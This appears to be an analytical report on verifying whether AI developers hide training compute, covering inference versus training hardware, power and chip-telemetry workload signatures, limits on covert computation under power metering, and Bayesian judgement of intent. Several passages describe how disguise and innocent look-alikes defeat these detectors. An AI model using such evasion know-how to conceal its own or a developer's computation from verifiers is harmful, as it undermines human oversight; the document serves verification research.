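The slow connections barely affect customers. A group that produces a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, sends only 0.032 Gbit/s. They slow training much more, because the groups must exchange parameter updates after each step. For the trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, each group has to send 2 TB, which takes about 4.4 hours at 1 Gbit/s. In a run of 500,000 steps, the exchanges alone would take more than 250 years. If the GB200 chips each have a 400 Gbit/s connection, 128 of them can send the same data in a third of a second, and the exchanges add up to about two days.

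The first company's hardware therefore supports its statement fairly well, though less strongly than the 250-year figure alone would indicate. Some training methods let each group work alone for several hundred steps before exchanging data. With one exchange every 500 steps, the total falls to about 185 days, and compressing the data would reduce it further. These methods may produce a somewhat worse model, and each group needs enough memory to hold the whole model during training. Groups of Groq chips would not have enough, but groups of chips like Google's TPU 8i would.

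An honest company might well buy the same racks as the second company, even though they are much better for training than its stated purpose requires. It may not know how its needs will change, and racks that can do either kind of work are easier to rent out or resell if its customers leave. Lambda, a cloud company, advertises the newer Rubin version of the NVL72 as "one platform for training and serving at scale". Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* calls the Rubin chip a "training and inference workhorse". Tight links also help to serve very large models, so even a company with no interest in training may want them.

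A likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence by dividing the probability of the observation if the suspicion is true by its probability if the suspicion is false. If 95% of companies with a secret training project and 70% of honest inference companies would choose tightly linked racks, the ratio is 95/70, or about 1.4, which should hardly change anyone's opinion. If the rest would choose weakly linked chips, the ratio for those chips is 5/30, or one-sixth, which counts substantially against secret training. These percentages are illustrative, and advertisements show what sellers think buyers want rather than what buyers choose. But even if only 40% of honest companies bought tightly linked racks, the ratio for those racks would be only about 2.4.

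The network between the racks might reveal more. A company that only serves customers can divide its chips into groups of perhaps a thousand, so it has little need for full-speed links across all 46,000. If the second site had such links, there would be fewer honest explanations, though the owner could be a cloud company that expects to rent the whole site to a developer for training. An outsider would also need to see the network plans or records of switch purchases, since the cables are inside the building.

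### Inference chips in AI development

Even the first site might contribute to undisclosed development, because reinforcement learning uses inference to generate the attempts that a model is trained on. Generation needs only a third as many FLOP per token as the training that follows, but it usually runs at lower utilisation. If utilisation is 5% for generation and 40% for training, generation takes 73% of the chip time. If generation reaches 20% utilisation, it still takes 40%. A developer could move all of that work to an inference site and keep a much smaller training cluster elsewhere.

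The connection between the two sites would not have to be fast. The inference site sends text, which takes up little space, and periodically receives an updated copy of the model. At one byte per parameter, the trillion-parameter model would take about 2.2 hours to reach a group over a 1 Gbit/s link. Each group could receive a new copy several times a day while it kept generating attempts with the old one.

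Manufacturers now openly design chips for this work. Google Cloud describes the TPU 8i as "optimized for inference and reinforcement learning", and Vahdat notes that both of Google's new chips can run various workloads. Classifying the 8i as a chip only for serving customers would rely on a distinction that Google does not make. Google Cloud also plans another version, the TPU 8tx, for confidential inference and small-scale training.

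Synthetic data is even easier to produce on inference chips, because it needs no return traffic. In the earlier example, a model with one trillion active parameters writes ten trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP. One full group of 1,152 TPU 8i chips could do this in about 200 days at 10% utilisation. Writing training data is the same kind of work for the chip as answering a customer, so an observer would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as customer records or tests of what the chips run.

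Older rules for judging hardware were based on the assumption that inference comes after development, so an observer could subtract every inference-only site from a developer's capacity and look for secret work in what remained. Scher and Thiergart also propose excluding sites that cannot support a large training run, but they acknowledge that international agreements may eventually have to cover inference and the training that follows the main run. Inference chips still limit what a developer can do alone, because the original model has to be trained on other hardware. But a developer can do that training openly or download a model that someone else has published.

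### Vaynman and Volpe's two questions

The same difficulty arises with other technologies, as in the argument over Iraq's aluminium tubes before the 2003 war. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that two factors determine how hard it is to control a dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military uses: whether an observer can tell its military and civilian versions apart, and how deeply the armed forces and the civilian economy depend on it.

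They call the first property distinguishability, and judge it by the technology's physical features, how states develop it, where they deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Long-range rockets show that distinguishability can change. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still used open launch pads. American analysts could then tell them apart, so the two countries agreed to limit missiles without inspections.

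Military and civilian uses of AI chips are hard to distinguish. An army and a translation company can buy the same Rubin chips, install them in the same kind of building and train their models with the same software. An operator can convert the chips from one use to the other in minutes by stopping one program and starting another, which is faster than converting almost any weapon. Unlike the distinction between missiles and space rockets, the distinction between training and inference chips doesn't separate military from civilian uses, because both kinds of model need training and inference.

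An observer looking for undisclosed AI development also has a slightly different problem from the one Vaynman and Volpe describe, because the secret project may be entirely civilian, such as a new product a company is hiding from its rivals. The observer could then correctly conclude that the hardware has no military purpose and still not know whether the stated plan was complete.

The second property, which Vaynman and Volpe call integration, matters mainly because inspectors could accidentally learn information unrelated to their search. Google Cloud names a financial firm, a developer of driverless cars and a maker of video tools among the users of its chips, so an inspector looking for a secret model in a cloud data centre might also see the trade secrets of companies with no connection to it. Deep integration also makes a surplus harder for outside observers to interpret, because each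 additional civilian use is another possible innocent explanation.

Of the 24 armament technologies that Vaynman and Volpe compared, five were both hard to distinguish and deeply integrated, including cyber weapons and drones. States failed to agree on limits for almost all of these five, and Vaynman and Volpe expect the same for AI. They did not test this directly, because their sample covers only weapons and the platforms that carry them, not components such as microprocessors. Their prediction also concerns military AI in general rather than the few sites that can train the largest models.

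A very large computing cluster with a single tenant may resemble a nuclear plant. Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few other uses, and Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted intrusive inspections partly because inspectors would learn little about anything else. Inspectors of a single-tenant cluster might also learn little else, provided they could avoid learning how the tenant builds its models. A cloud data centre with thousands of customers would be much harder to inspect without revealing unrelated information.

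States could also agree to make the hardware easier to distinguish. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors with physical access could enforce slow connections between groups of chips without seeing any code, and that this would require minor changes to existing technology. They also recommend starting work on inference-only chips early. A site limited in either way would be a poor place to train a large model from scratch, but it could still produce synthetic data for a model being trained elsewhere.

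## What power and chip readings show about the work being done

The same chips can often either train a model or serve customers, but they draw electricity in different patterns for each. A pattern typical of one kind of work is called a workload signature. If a developer says that a site only serves customers, a training signature in the site's power records or chip readings would be evidence against that statement.

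### Why training has a rhythm

A large training run consists of many short steps. In each step, every chip processes its own share of the data and then exchanges results with the others. No chip can begin the next step until the exchange ends. Chips draw more power while they calculate than while they exchange results, and because they all wait for one another, their power use rises and falls together.

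*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a training cycle that repeats about once a second. The chips spend 55% to 80% of each cycle calculating, and power drops by about 30% while they exchange data. If one training run used a whole site with 100 MW of IT power, the site's demand could fall and recover by up to 30 MW about every second. Data-centre companies and grid operators already treat these swings as an engineering problem.

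Inference for customers has no such steady rhythm, because the amount of work changes as new requests join and finished ones leave at every step. Each request also begins with a short burst of heavy calculation while the chips process the customer's text, and these bursts come whenever customers send something.

Synchronisation also makes the signature of training much larger. Suppose the power draw of each of 10,000 chips varies by 100 watts (W). If the chips are synchronised, the total varies by 10,000 × 100 W, or 1 MW. If they vary independently, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically varies by only about √10,000 × 100 W, or 10 kW.

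### Readings from inside the chip

Nvidia's chips already report many measurements of their own operation. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of these once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and the rate at which data entered and left the chip. None of the nine shows what a model contains or what data it is being trained on.

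Researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers divided the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, such as its average power and how regularly the power varied. They then used these features to fit a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to recognise training.

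The program classified 98.2% of windows correctly, identifying 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagging 3.1% of the others. Rahman and Tajdari present this as their result for ordinary workloads, but they calculated it from 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must also include nearly all of the 421 runs in which they had disguised the training. On ordinary workloads alone, the program made no mistakes on new runs of workloads used to develop it, and averaged 97.6% on kinds of workload that were not. The 97.6% is probably the better guide to practice, because a real data centre runs many programs that nobody has tested.

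Even that figure comes from machines with at most eight GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they did not test a service with many simultaneous users, which is what most honest inference sites run. They also tested only Nvidia chips, while Google and Anthropic do much of their work on TPUs or Trainium.

At a false-alarm rate of 3.1%, an honest site with 46,000 chips, like the one in the earlier comparison, would have about 1,400 chips flagged in any half-minute. A verifier could ignore scattered alarms and look for thousands of chips that stay flagged together, as they would during a large training run. This would not help if the site ran one unusual but innocent program on all its chips, because the program would trigger false alarms on all of them at once.

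A cloud company can take these readings from its own chips while a customer rents them. An outside inspector would get the readings through software the operator controls, and could rely on them only if the hardware protected them from tampering until they reached the inspector. Rahman and Tajdari leave building such hardware to others.

### A probe on the power cable

An inspector can avoid relying on the operator's software by measuring the electricity that enters a chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took about 10 million measurements a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI, one of which was an idle chip.

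A random forest also classified each recording as training, inference or something else. It was correct 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. Labelling every recording "training" would have been correct 55% of the time.

A single chip does not exchange results with other chips, so the once-a-second exchange cannot explain this success. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, the part of each step in which the chip changes the model's parameters. The update seems to depend more on moving data than on arithmetic, so the chip briefly draws less power. Inference does not change the parameters, so it has no such dip.

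Such a fast probe may not be necessary. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the measurement rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 a second, accuracy fell only to about 95%. Cheaper equipment might do nearly as well, though somebody would still have to fit it inside the server. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would also need continuous on-site monitoring. A site with 46,000 chips would need 46,000 probes to cover them all, so inspectors would probably have to monitor only a sample.

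The recordings of inference cover only prompt processing, in which the chip reads a text, not the token-by-token writing of an answer. Gargiulo and Kulp may therefore have tested the harder case, since prompt processing keeps the arithmetic units busy, as training does. But a real service spends much of its time writing answers, and their results do not show how the program would classify that work. They also do not show whether a program trained on data from one H200 would work on another H200 or on a different kind of chip.

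### A meter for the whole building

The least intrusive place to measure power is where it enters the building, and Kimpson and colleagues designed a test for a meter there. Such a meter measures a large training run's power use together with that of everything else on the site. The timing of training steps also varies, because one overheated chip or congested network link slows every chip that waits for it, for anything from seconds to hours.

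To follow a drifting rhythm, they borrowed a method from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. They divide a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measure the strength of 23 frequencies in each, from about 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second. A program then looks for the path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies without jumping about. The score of a path is

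V = (ΣL − ΣJ) / 36

where L is how far the chosen frequency stands out from the rest of its frame, on a logarithmic scale, and J is how many frequency steps the path moves between one frame and the next. Training produces a path that stays strong for the whole recording, while the best path through an inference recording only connects random peaks. The test raises an alarm if V is above a threshold that only 1% of inference recordings exceed.

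Kimpson and colleagues tried this on simulated recordings with several amounts of drift. For each amount, they used 200 recordings with a large training run and 200 with inference instead. The test detected every training run when drift was moderate and 96% when it was greatest. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98% of training runs when there was no drift, but only 23% when drift was moderate.

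The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, because the readings then fall at nearly the same point in any cycle that lasts about a second. Electricity bills and hourly records therefore contain none of this information. An inspector would need permission or a legal right to install a suitable meter, but would not need access to any chip.

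The 96% figure comes entirely from synthetic data. The training part of the simulation follows published measurements, but companies keep measurements of whole facilities secret, so nobody could check it against a real site. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. They also assume that the power equipment between the chips and the meter passes the rhythm on unchanged. Their result is weaker evidence than the measurements on real chips, because it shows only that the test should work if real data centres behave like the simulated one.

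The test may also search the wrong frequencies for the largest runs. The 500,000-step run in the earlier example took about 25 days, or 4.3 seconds per step. That is slower than the slowest rhythm in the search, which repeats every 3.3 seconds. A verifier could extend the search to slower rhythms, but would need longer frames to measure them.

### From five minutes to a whole day

Even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site, because a day contains 288 five-minute windows. That adds up to nearly ninety a month.

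Kimpson and colleagues reduce this problem by combining the windows. For each window they find p, roughly the proportion of inference windows that score at least as high, and multiply a running total by 1 / (2√p). They raise an alarm when the total reaches 1,000. A window that scores in the top 1% multiplies the total by five, so five in a row are enough to raise the alarm. A typical inference window, with p = 0.5, reduces the total by about 30%.

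In 2,000 simulated days of honest inference, this method raised three false alarms. An undisguised training run should score high in nearly every window and set off the alarm within about half an hour. But the calculation assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent. At a real site, the same innocent process might affect every window for weeks. Watching for longer would then make the verifier more confident of a wrong answer.

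All three studies also tested disguised training. Accuracy fell, to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case, but disguising the training usually wasted some of the operator's computing capacity.

### Innocent work that looks like training

Rahman and Tajdari examined 286 non-training set-ups on an H100, nearly all of them kinds of inference, and calculated how much arithmetic the chip did for each byte of data it moved. In 101 of them (35%), this ratio fell within the range typical of training. An observer who measured only the ratio would often mistake inference for training, so Rahman and Tajdari's program also uses changes in the readings over time.

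Changes over time can also mislead an observer. In batch inference, a company runs a model on a large stored set of material, for example to test it on thousands of questions overnight. All the work is available from the start, so the chips can process it in equal portions with regular pauses between them, and their power use may rise and fall much as it does in training. Servers that only process prompts may show the same pattern when busy.

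Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that were not training and tested three classification programs on them. The loads included inference with requests arriving at regular intervals, a program unrelated to AI with a similar cycle, and the cycle of a chip's own power controller. All three programs mistook all five loads for training in at least 97% of recordings. In one load, the chip did all the work of a training step and then discarded the result. No measurement of power could distinguish that from training, because the chip does the same work in both cases.

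Some of these loads would probably matter less at a real site. Kimpson and colleagues found that the controller on a real A100 cycles roughly every two to three seconds, but the controllers of separate chips are not synchronised. Their cycles should mostly cancel out across a large site, as in the calculation with 10,000 chips. Batch inference is harder to dismiss, since an honest company may run it on thousands of chips at once.

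Look-alikes can greatly reduce the value of an alarm. A test that detects 96% of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1% has a likelihood ratio of 96, compared with about 1.4 for the discovery of tightly linked racks in the earlier example. But the 1% applies only to the kind of inference in the simulation. Suppose that honest sites spend a tenth of their time on batch work that always sets off the alarm. The false-alarm rate is then

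0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 1% = 10.9%

and the likelihood ratio falls to about nine. That is still much stronger evidence than the type of rack, although how suspicious the observer should finally be also depends on how likely secret training was before the test.

A verifier could keep a list of the cycles with innocent causes at each site and check every alarm against it. Gravitational-wave researchers do this with the noise of their own instruments. The verifier would need enough access to study the site's equipment, which would remove part of the advantage of a meter outside the building. It might be simpler to ask the operator what was running at the time and compare the answer with the operator's records.

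The opposite mistake is also possible. A site that only generates synthetic data or attempts for reinforcement learning produces readings that look like inference, so it could show no sign of training on any of these tests and still be contributing to an undisclosed model. None of the three studies lists reinforcement learning among its workloads, so it isn't known how well the tests would recognise it even when the same chips also do the learning.

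### Measuring how much computation ran

If a developer openly trains models at a site, an observer learns nothing new by detecting a training signature there. The observer needs to know whether the site did more computation than the declared training required, and can't determine that from the signature. A run of 10^26 FLOP could have the same rhythm and power draw as a run of 10^25 FLOP but last ten times as long.

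A power meter seems well suited to this question, because every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relation:

E = r × C + E₀

Here E is the energy the meter records, C is the number of operations, r is the average energy per operation, and E₀ is the energy used by everything else, such as cooling and idle circuits. If r and E₀ were known constants, the observer could calculate C from an electricity bill.

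The energy a chip uses per operation varies with the kind of arithmetic. In measurements on Nvidia's A100, it ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a 25-fold difference. Most of that difference came from the number format, because multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes far more circuitry than multiplying two 8-bit ones. Even within 16-bit arithmetic, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

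These measurements of energy per operation include the chip's idle power, so dividing the chip's total power by them gives the number of operations per second. An A100 that draws 300 W for 16-bit arithmetic may be doing from 137 to 273 trillion operations a second. If the observer doesn't know the number format, the range is about 15 to 382 trillion.

### How much could go unnoticed

Kimpson and colleagues then asked how much undeclared work a chip could do without using more energy than the declared work might have needed. They express this as a share of declared machine capacity, the most operations the chip could perform in the declared number format over the same period. In the worst case the share is 1.16, so the meter readings could be consistent with hidden work equal to 1.16 times that capacity. The share can exceed one because an A100 performs some kinds of arithmetic faster than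 the declared kind.

Two limits determine how much work could be hidden. The hidden work's energy use must fall within the uncertainty about energy, and the work must fit into the time that declared work leaves free. As declared work increases, that uncertainty grows but the free time shrinks. A chip fully occupied with declared work has no room for anything else, whatever the meter reads. This assumes that the declared work really ran, which a power meter cannot confirm.

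The 1.16 figure is an upper limit that combines the worst value of every unknown, and a real workload might never reach all of them at once. Kimpson and colleagues showed that hidden work amounting to at least 0.41 of capacity could escape notice on a real A100, so the worst case for that chip lies between 0.41 and 1.16. However, the 1.16 assumes that the verifier has checked the number format of the declared work, so a verifier with only a power meter would know even less.

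Further checks reduce the limit considerably. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it and adds one more.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work not excluded, as a share of declared capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much energy as those in a measured AI calculation | 0.071 |
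| The chip was working throughout, so its idle power was not that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The fall from 1.16 to 0.34 requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, because r also depends on the voltage, which changes with the clock. According to Kimpson and colleagues, no available method can reliably establish the clock speed, and without it the limit stays at about 1. The next fall comes from an assumption rather than a check. The assumption is based on two versions of a calculation from one layer of a small language model, and other useful work might take less energy. A verifier could therefore achieve 0.059 only in favourable conditions that do not exist yet.

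If the hidden work is the training of a leading model, it probably uses 16-bit arithmetic. This assumption is easier to defend, and it lowers the limit from 1.16 to 0.66 without any re-running. It is less certain for newer chips than for the A100, because they can also train in 8-bit arithmetic.

At a large site with 100,000 H100-equivalents at 10^15 FLOP/s each, even 0.059 comes to 5.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s, enough to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 20 days. This calculation applies a result for single A100s to a whole site of other chips, and Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that the result extends that far. They measured energy with the chip's own counter. An external meter would also record cooling and losses in the power supply, which would add to the uncertainty.

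Power meters are much better for checking whether chips are idle. Kimpson and colleagues measured an idle A100 drawing between 63 and 96 W, and their study of facility power gives about 370 W for a fully busy one. For 10,000 such chips, the difference is roughly 3 MW. If a developer says its surplus chips are waiting for future customers, a few weeks of ordinary meter readings could show whether they are idle, without identifying the work or counting its operations.

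## From unexplained capacity to a judgement about intent

An observer who has counted a developer's chips, estimated what its plans require and still found chips left over may conclude that the developer is hiding something. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The developer has a certain amount of computing capacity.
2. Its stated plan does not need that much.
3. No innocent explanation accounts for the difference.
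4. Therefore the developer has a purpose that it has not disclosed.

Photographs, permits and company filings can support the first premise. Estimates of a known site's IT power are usually right to within a factor of about 1.4, and observers can often correct them using the owner's later statements. The second premise is less certain, because developers rarely state how much computing a plan needs, and ordinary experiments may take several times as much chip time as the announced training run. A breakdown of the developer's chip time would settle the matter.

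No measurement can settle the third premise in the same way, because it covers every possible innocent explanation, including those nobody has thought of. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) is a collection of articles written for CIA analysts. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer warns that people are rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and that an analyst who never considers the correct hypothesis cannot arrive at it. He recommends asking a group of analysts with different perspectives to draw up the list of hypotheses.

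An observer who rules out a long list of innocent explanations may still be wrong to reject them. Suppose the observer thinks of eight and is 90% sure that each is false. If the eight judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Explanations can also combine. A company may have bought a third of its spare chips for customers who never came, a third to resell and a third because a subsidy was about to expire. An observer who asked whether each explanation could account for the whole surplus would wrongly reject all three.

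The judgement also depends on what counts as innocent. A company that secretly trains a new model to surprise its rivals is engaged in undisclosed AI development, but it may have no obligation to tell anyone. A competitor would want to detect that project, while a treaty inspector would care only if it broke the treaty. From here on, a hidden programme means AI development that the developer has concealed even though a law, an agreement or its own promise required disclosure.

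Even if all three premises are true, they do not prove that the chips are being used for undisclosed AI development. A state could be using them for other secret work, such as simulating weapons. The owner may also not yet have decided how to use them.

### What else could explain a surplus

China's recent building boom provides examples of most of the innocent explanations. Three of the accounts below, by Tom's Hardware, AIwire and TechSpot, relay the same MIT Technology Review investigation, so they are not independent of one another.

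China's data-centre boom followed the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* reports that companies raced to stockpile AI chips and, at the height of the boom, announced more than 500 data-centre projects within a few months. A government scheme to build computing hubs in the western provinces, costing up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion), also attracted speculators. AIwire (2025) reports that many of the firms and investors had little expertise in AI.

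Demand then fell short of expectations. Of 144 companies that registered in 2024 to develop large language models, only about 10% were still investing actively in large-scale training when Sixth Tone's article appeared. The article attributes this largely to DeepSeek, whose cheap and freely available models gave other companies less reason to train their own. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* emphasises location more. Some western sites lacked fast data connections, skilled staff and nearby customers, and used only 20% to 30% of their capacity, against an official goal of more than 60%. Both explanations may be right, and neither involves undisclosed AI development.

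Other owners seem never to have cared much about computing. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*, some companies used AI data centres to qualify for cheap land or subsidised green electricity, and some sold the electricity back to the grid at a profit. Others obtained loans and tax incentives and left the buildings unused. Local officials had their own motives. Shaanxi, which the national scheme had not selected as a hub, built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming one later.

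China's central government may have another reason to want more computing than the country's AI developers need. Ma (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reports that the new five-year plan for energy explicitly links the electricity system to computing, and he infers that the government wants data centres to absorb surplus renewable power. This is a cautious inference about intent from a planning document, but if it is correct, the government would welcome data centres partly because they use a lot of electricity.

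Such motives can produce a surplus at the national level. China's plan for 2021 to 2023 called for more than 200 × 10^18 FLOP/s of computing power, and by 2024 the country had 268 × 10^18, according to The Strategist. An observer who treated the target as the declared need would have found about a third more capacity than the plan required. Some of the excess came from an extra year of growth, and The Strategist attributes much of the overbuilding to competition between provinces.

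Owners with too many chips may try to sell them. A Chinese data-centre project manager quoted by TechSpot said that everyone seemed to be selling but there were few buyers. A company could therefore hold a large surplus that it had been trying to sell for months.

Speculation and bad forecasts also happen outside China. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) explains that AI companies have to plan their investments without knowing future demand, and that outsiders also struggle to forecast it because detailed data are scarce. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) compares data centres whose financing assumes many years of heavy use with the fibre-optic networks that telecom companies overbuilt in the early 2000s. Sixth Tone cites some estimates that 85% to 95% of the American fibre lay unused for a long time. An industry can therefore build several times the capacity it needs without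 anyone having a secret use for the excess.

A company may also value chips because it can decide later what to do with them. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) notes that the largest cloud companies can use scarce hardware to develop models, use it to run models for customers, or rent it out by the hour, and that they choose according to the return on capital. Such a company might truthfully say that it had not yet decided how to use its new chips.

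Each explanation predicts further evidence that an observer could look for:

| Explanation | State of the chips | What else the observer should find |
|---|---|---|
| Expected demand | Idle now, busier each month | Customer contracts, new sales staff, forecasts given to lenders |
| Speculative building | Idle | Heavy debt, few AI staff, a search for tenants |
| Resale or rental | In storage, or busy with tenants' work | Sales listings, leases, rental income |
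| Buying ahead of export controls | In storage, or installed slowly | Orders bunched just before new rules take effect |
| Prestige or subsidy | Idle | Grant applications, public ceremonies, a site near cheap power but far from customers |
| Bad forecasting | Idle for a long time | Cancelled orders, write-downs, price cuts |
| Commercial secrecy | Busy | Researchers on the staff and, eventually, a product |
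| Keeping options open | Idle, or busy with changing work | Short leases, internal papers that compare several uses |
| Hidden programme | Busy, or idle until it begins | Researchers on the staff, false or missing records, no customers |

Heuer recommends a similar table, with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. The analyst uses it to judge the diagnosticity of each piece of evidence, meaning how well it separates one hypothesis from another. A large electricity bill would rule out most explanations that involve idle chips. Purchases made just before an export ban have little diagnosticity, because a state planning a hidden programme would hurry to buy chips for the same reason as an ordinary company.

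Commercial secrecy is the hardest explanation to rule out. A legitimate secret project may use the same chips, employ the same kind of researchers and draw power in the same pattern as a forbidden one, so outside observers may not be able to tell them apart until the company releases a product. That may take a year or more, and cancelled products never appear.

### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change the observer's opinion. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

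Odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The probabilities in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured how common hidden programmes are. Suppose that 2% of developers have one. A developer with a hidden programme shows a surplus with probability 0.8, and a developer without one shows a surplus with probability 0.3. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, so after the observer finds a surplus the odds are

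(0.02 / 0.98) × (0.8 / 0.3) ≈ 0.054

which is a probability of about 5%. The same result may be clearer in whole numbers. Among 1,000 such developers, 20 have hidden programmes and 16 of those show a surplus. Of the other 980, 294 also show one. The observer would find 310 developers with a surplus, and 294 of them would have no hidden programme.

Now suppose the developer has declared that one of its sites is only for inference, and a power meter there detects a training signature. In the simulations described earlier, the meter test had a likelihood ratio of 96. The odds become 0.054 × 96, or about 5.2, and the probability rises to about 84%.

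The alarm is far more informative than the surplus, but the 84% assumes that the developer has not disguised its training and that honest sites do no innocent work that resembles training. It also assumes that the surplus and the alarm are independent, meaning that an honest developer with a surplus is no more likely to set off the alarm than one without. The table shows how the figure changes when each assumption fails on its own.

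| Change to the example | Likelihood ratio of the alarm | Probability of a hidden programme |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 84% |
| Disguise lets the test detect only 30% of training runs | 30 | 62% |
| 5% of honest inference sites do some harmless training | 17 | 48% |
| Honest sites spend a tenth of their time on work that always sets off the alarm | 9 | 32% |
| Honest developers fill a third of surpluses with such work | 2.8 | 13% |

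Even when a meter correctly detects undeclared training, an accusation of running a hidden programme may be wrong. For example, staff at an inference site may have fine-tuned a model for one customer without anyone updating the declaration.

The last row shows what happens when the two pieces of evidence are not independent. A company with spare chips has a good reason to run large batches of stored work on them, and those batches can look like training. That innocent decision would explain both why the surplus chips are busy and why the alarm went off, so an observer who multiplied the two likelihood ratios would count much of the same evidence twice.

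Disguise weakens a negative result more than a positive one. If the test detects 96% of training runs and finds nothing, the probability of a hidden programme falls from 5% to about 0.2%. If disguise has reduced detection to 30%, a negative result lowers the probability only to about 3.7%. An observer unaware of this reduction could easily go on treating negative results as reassuring when they are nearly worthless as evidence.

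The result also depends on the prior. With a prior of 0.2% instead of 2%, the surplus and the alarm together give a 34% probability of a hidden programme, and with a prior of 10% they give 97%. Two observers could therefore agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether to accuse the developer. The 0.3 probability that an honest developer shows a surplus is also uncertain, and China's experience suggests that it could be too low in a boom. If it is 0.6, a surplus raises the probability of a hidden programme only from 2% to 2.6%.

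### Screening many sites

An observer who tests many sites should expect false alarms even from an accurate test. If the observer tests 1,000 sites that have no hidden programme once each, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test will flag about ten of them. If one further site does have a hidden programme, the test will probably flag that too. The alarms alone would not show which of the roughly eleven flagged sites has the programme, and each would have about a 9% chance of being the one.

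Repeating the test makes this worse unless the observer demands stronger evidence each time. If the false alarms are independent and every site is tested once a month, about 114 of the 1,000 honest sites will fail at least once in a year. A result that would be surprising at a site chosen in advance is quite ordinary as the worst result among a thousand sites, so anyone who publishes evidence against a single site should state how many other sites they tested and how often.

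The observer could reduce false alarms by testing only developers that have a surplus. In the earlier example, with one site for each of the 1,000 developers, this would cut false alarms from about ten to three, but it would also miss the four hidden programmes that show no surplus. Those four would probably include the programmes whose developers planned their concealment carefully.

### When developers know about the test

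A developer that knows observers compare its capacity with its stated plans can inflate the plans. Fanti Rovetta (2020), in *Framing Deceptive Dynamics in Terms of Abductive Cognition*, analyses deception as intentionally misleading other people's hypothetical inferences, which are their guesses about what would explain the evidence. On that account, the developer can deceive observers without hiding any chips if it gives them an innocent explanation that they accept.

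In the example, a developer with a hidden programme originally showed a surplus with probability 0.8. If half-hearted concealment reduces this to 0.3, such developers show a surplus as often as honest ones, and a surplus is no longer evidence either way. If careful concealment reduces it to 0.1, honest developers who never worried about the comparison show a surplus three times as often as those with a hidden programme. The likelihood ratio is then a third, which makes a surplus mild evidence of honesty.

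Honest developers would adapt too. If a surplus brings awkward questions or bad publicity, they have reason to pad their forecasts or leave out numbers altogether. Observers' close attention to stated plans would then make those plans less informative about every developer.

Yarhi-Milo discusses a distinction that helps explain the weakness. An index is evidence that a state is unlikely to manipulate to project a false image. Her example is domestic unrest, which is an index for observers who believe that troubled governments start wars. Computing capacity is a fairly good index because faking it is expensive, but a stated plan is not, because it is very easy to change. A surplus is the difference between the two, so anyone who can change the plan can change the surplus just as easily.

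Observers should therefore prefer explanations that a developer would find hard to fake. Baker and colleagues point out that anyone can check the output of cryptocurrency mining quickly and with near-certainty, so a false claim to be mining would soon be exposed. A false claim to be running experiments might go undetected for years. Whistleblower programmes and records that follow chips from one holder to the next don't depend on what the developer says its chips are for, and Baker and colleagues expect both to remain useful even if a developer spreads its work over many small clusters.

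The tests can also become less useful even if nobody tries to evade them. Scher and Thiergart note that some methods, including certain ways of classifying workloads, are highly specific to how developers currently build large language models. If developers switch to a different approach because it works better, an observer may no longer detect training, even at sites whose owners have nothing to hide.

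### Capability, intention and expectation

Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, treats a state's intentions as the ways it feels it would act in a wide range of future situations, and adds that these are usually not specific, well-developed plans. A developer with spare chips may intend to train a much larger model if a rival does so first, and otherwise to rent the chips out. There is then no simple answer to whether the developer intends to train the larger model, and even documents stolen from its headquarters would not provide one.

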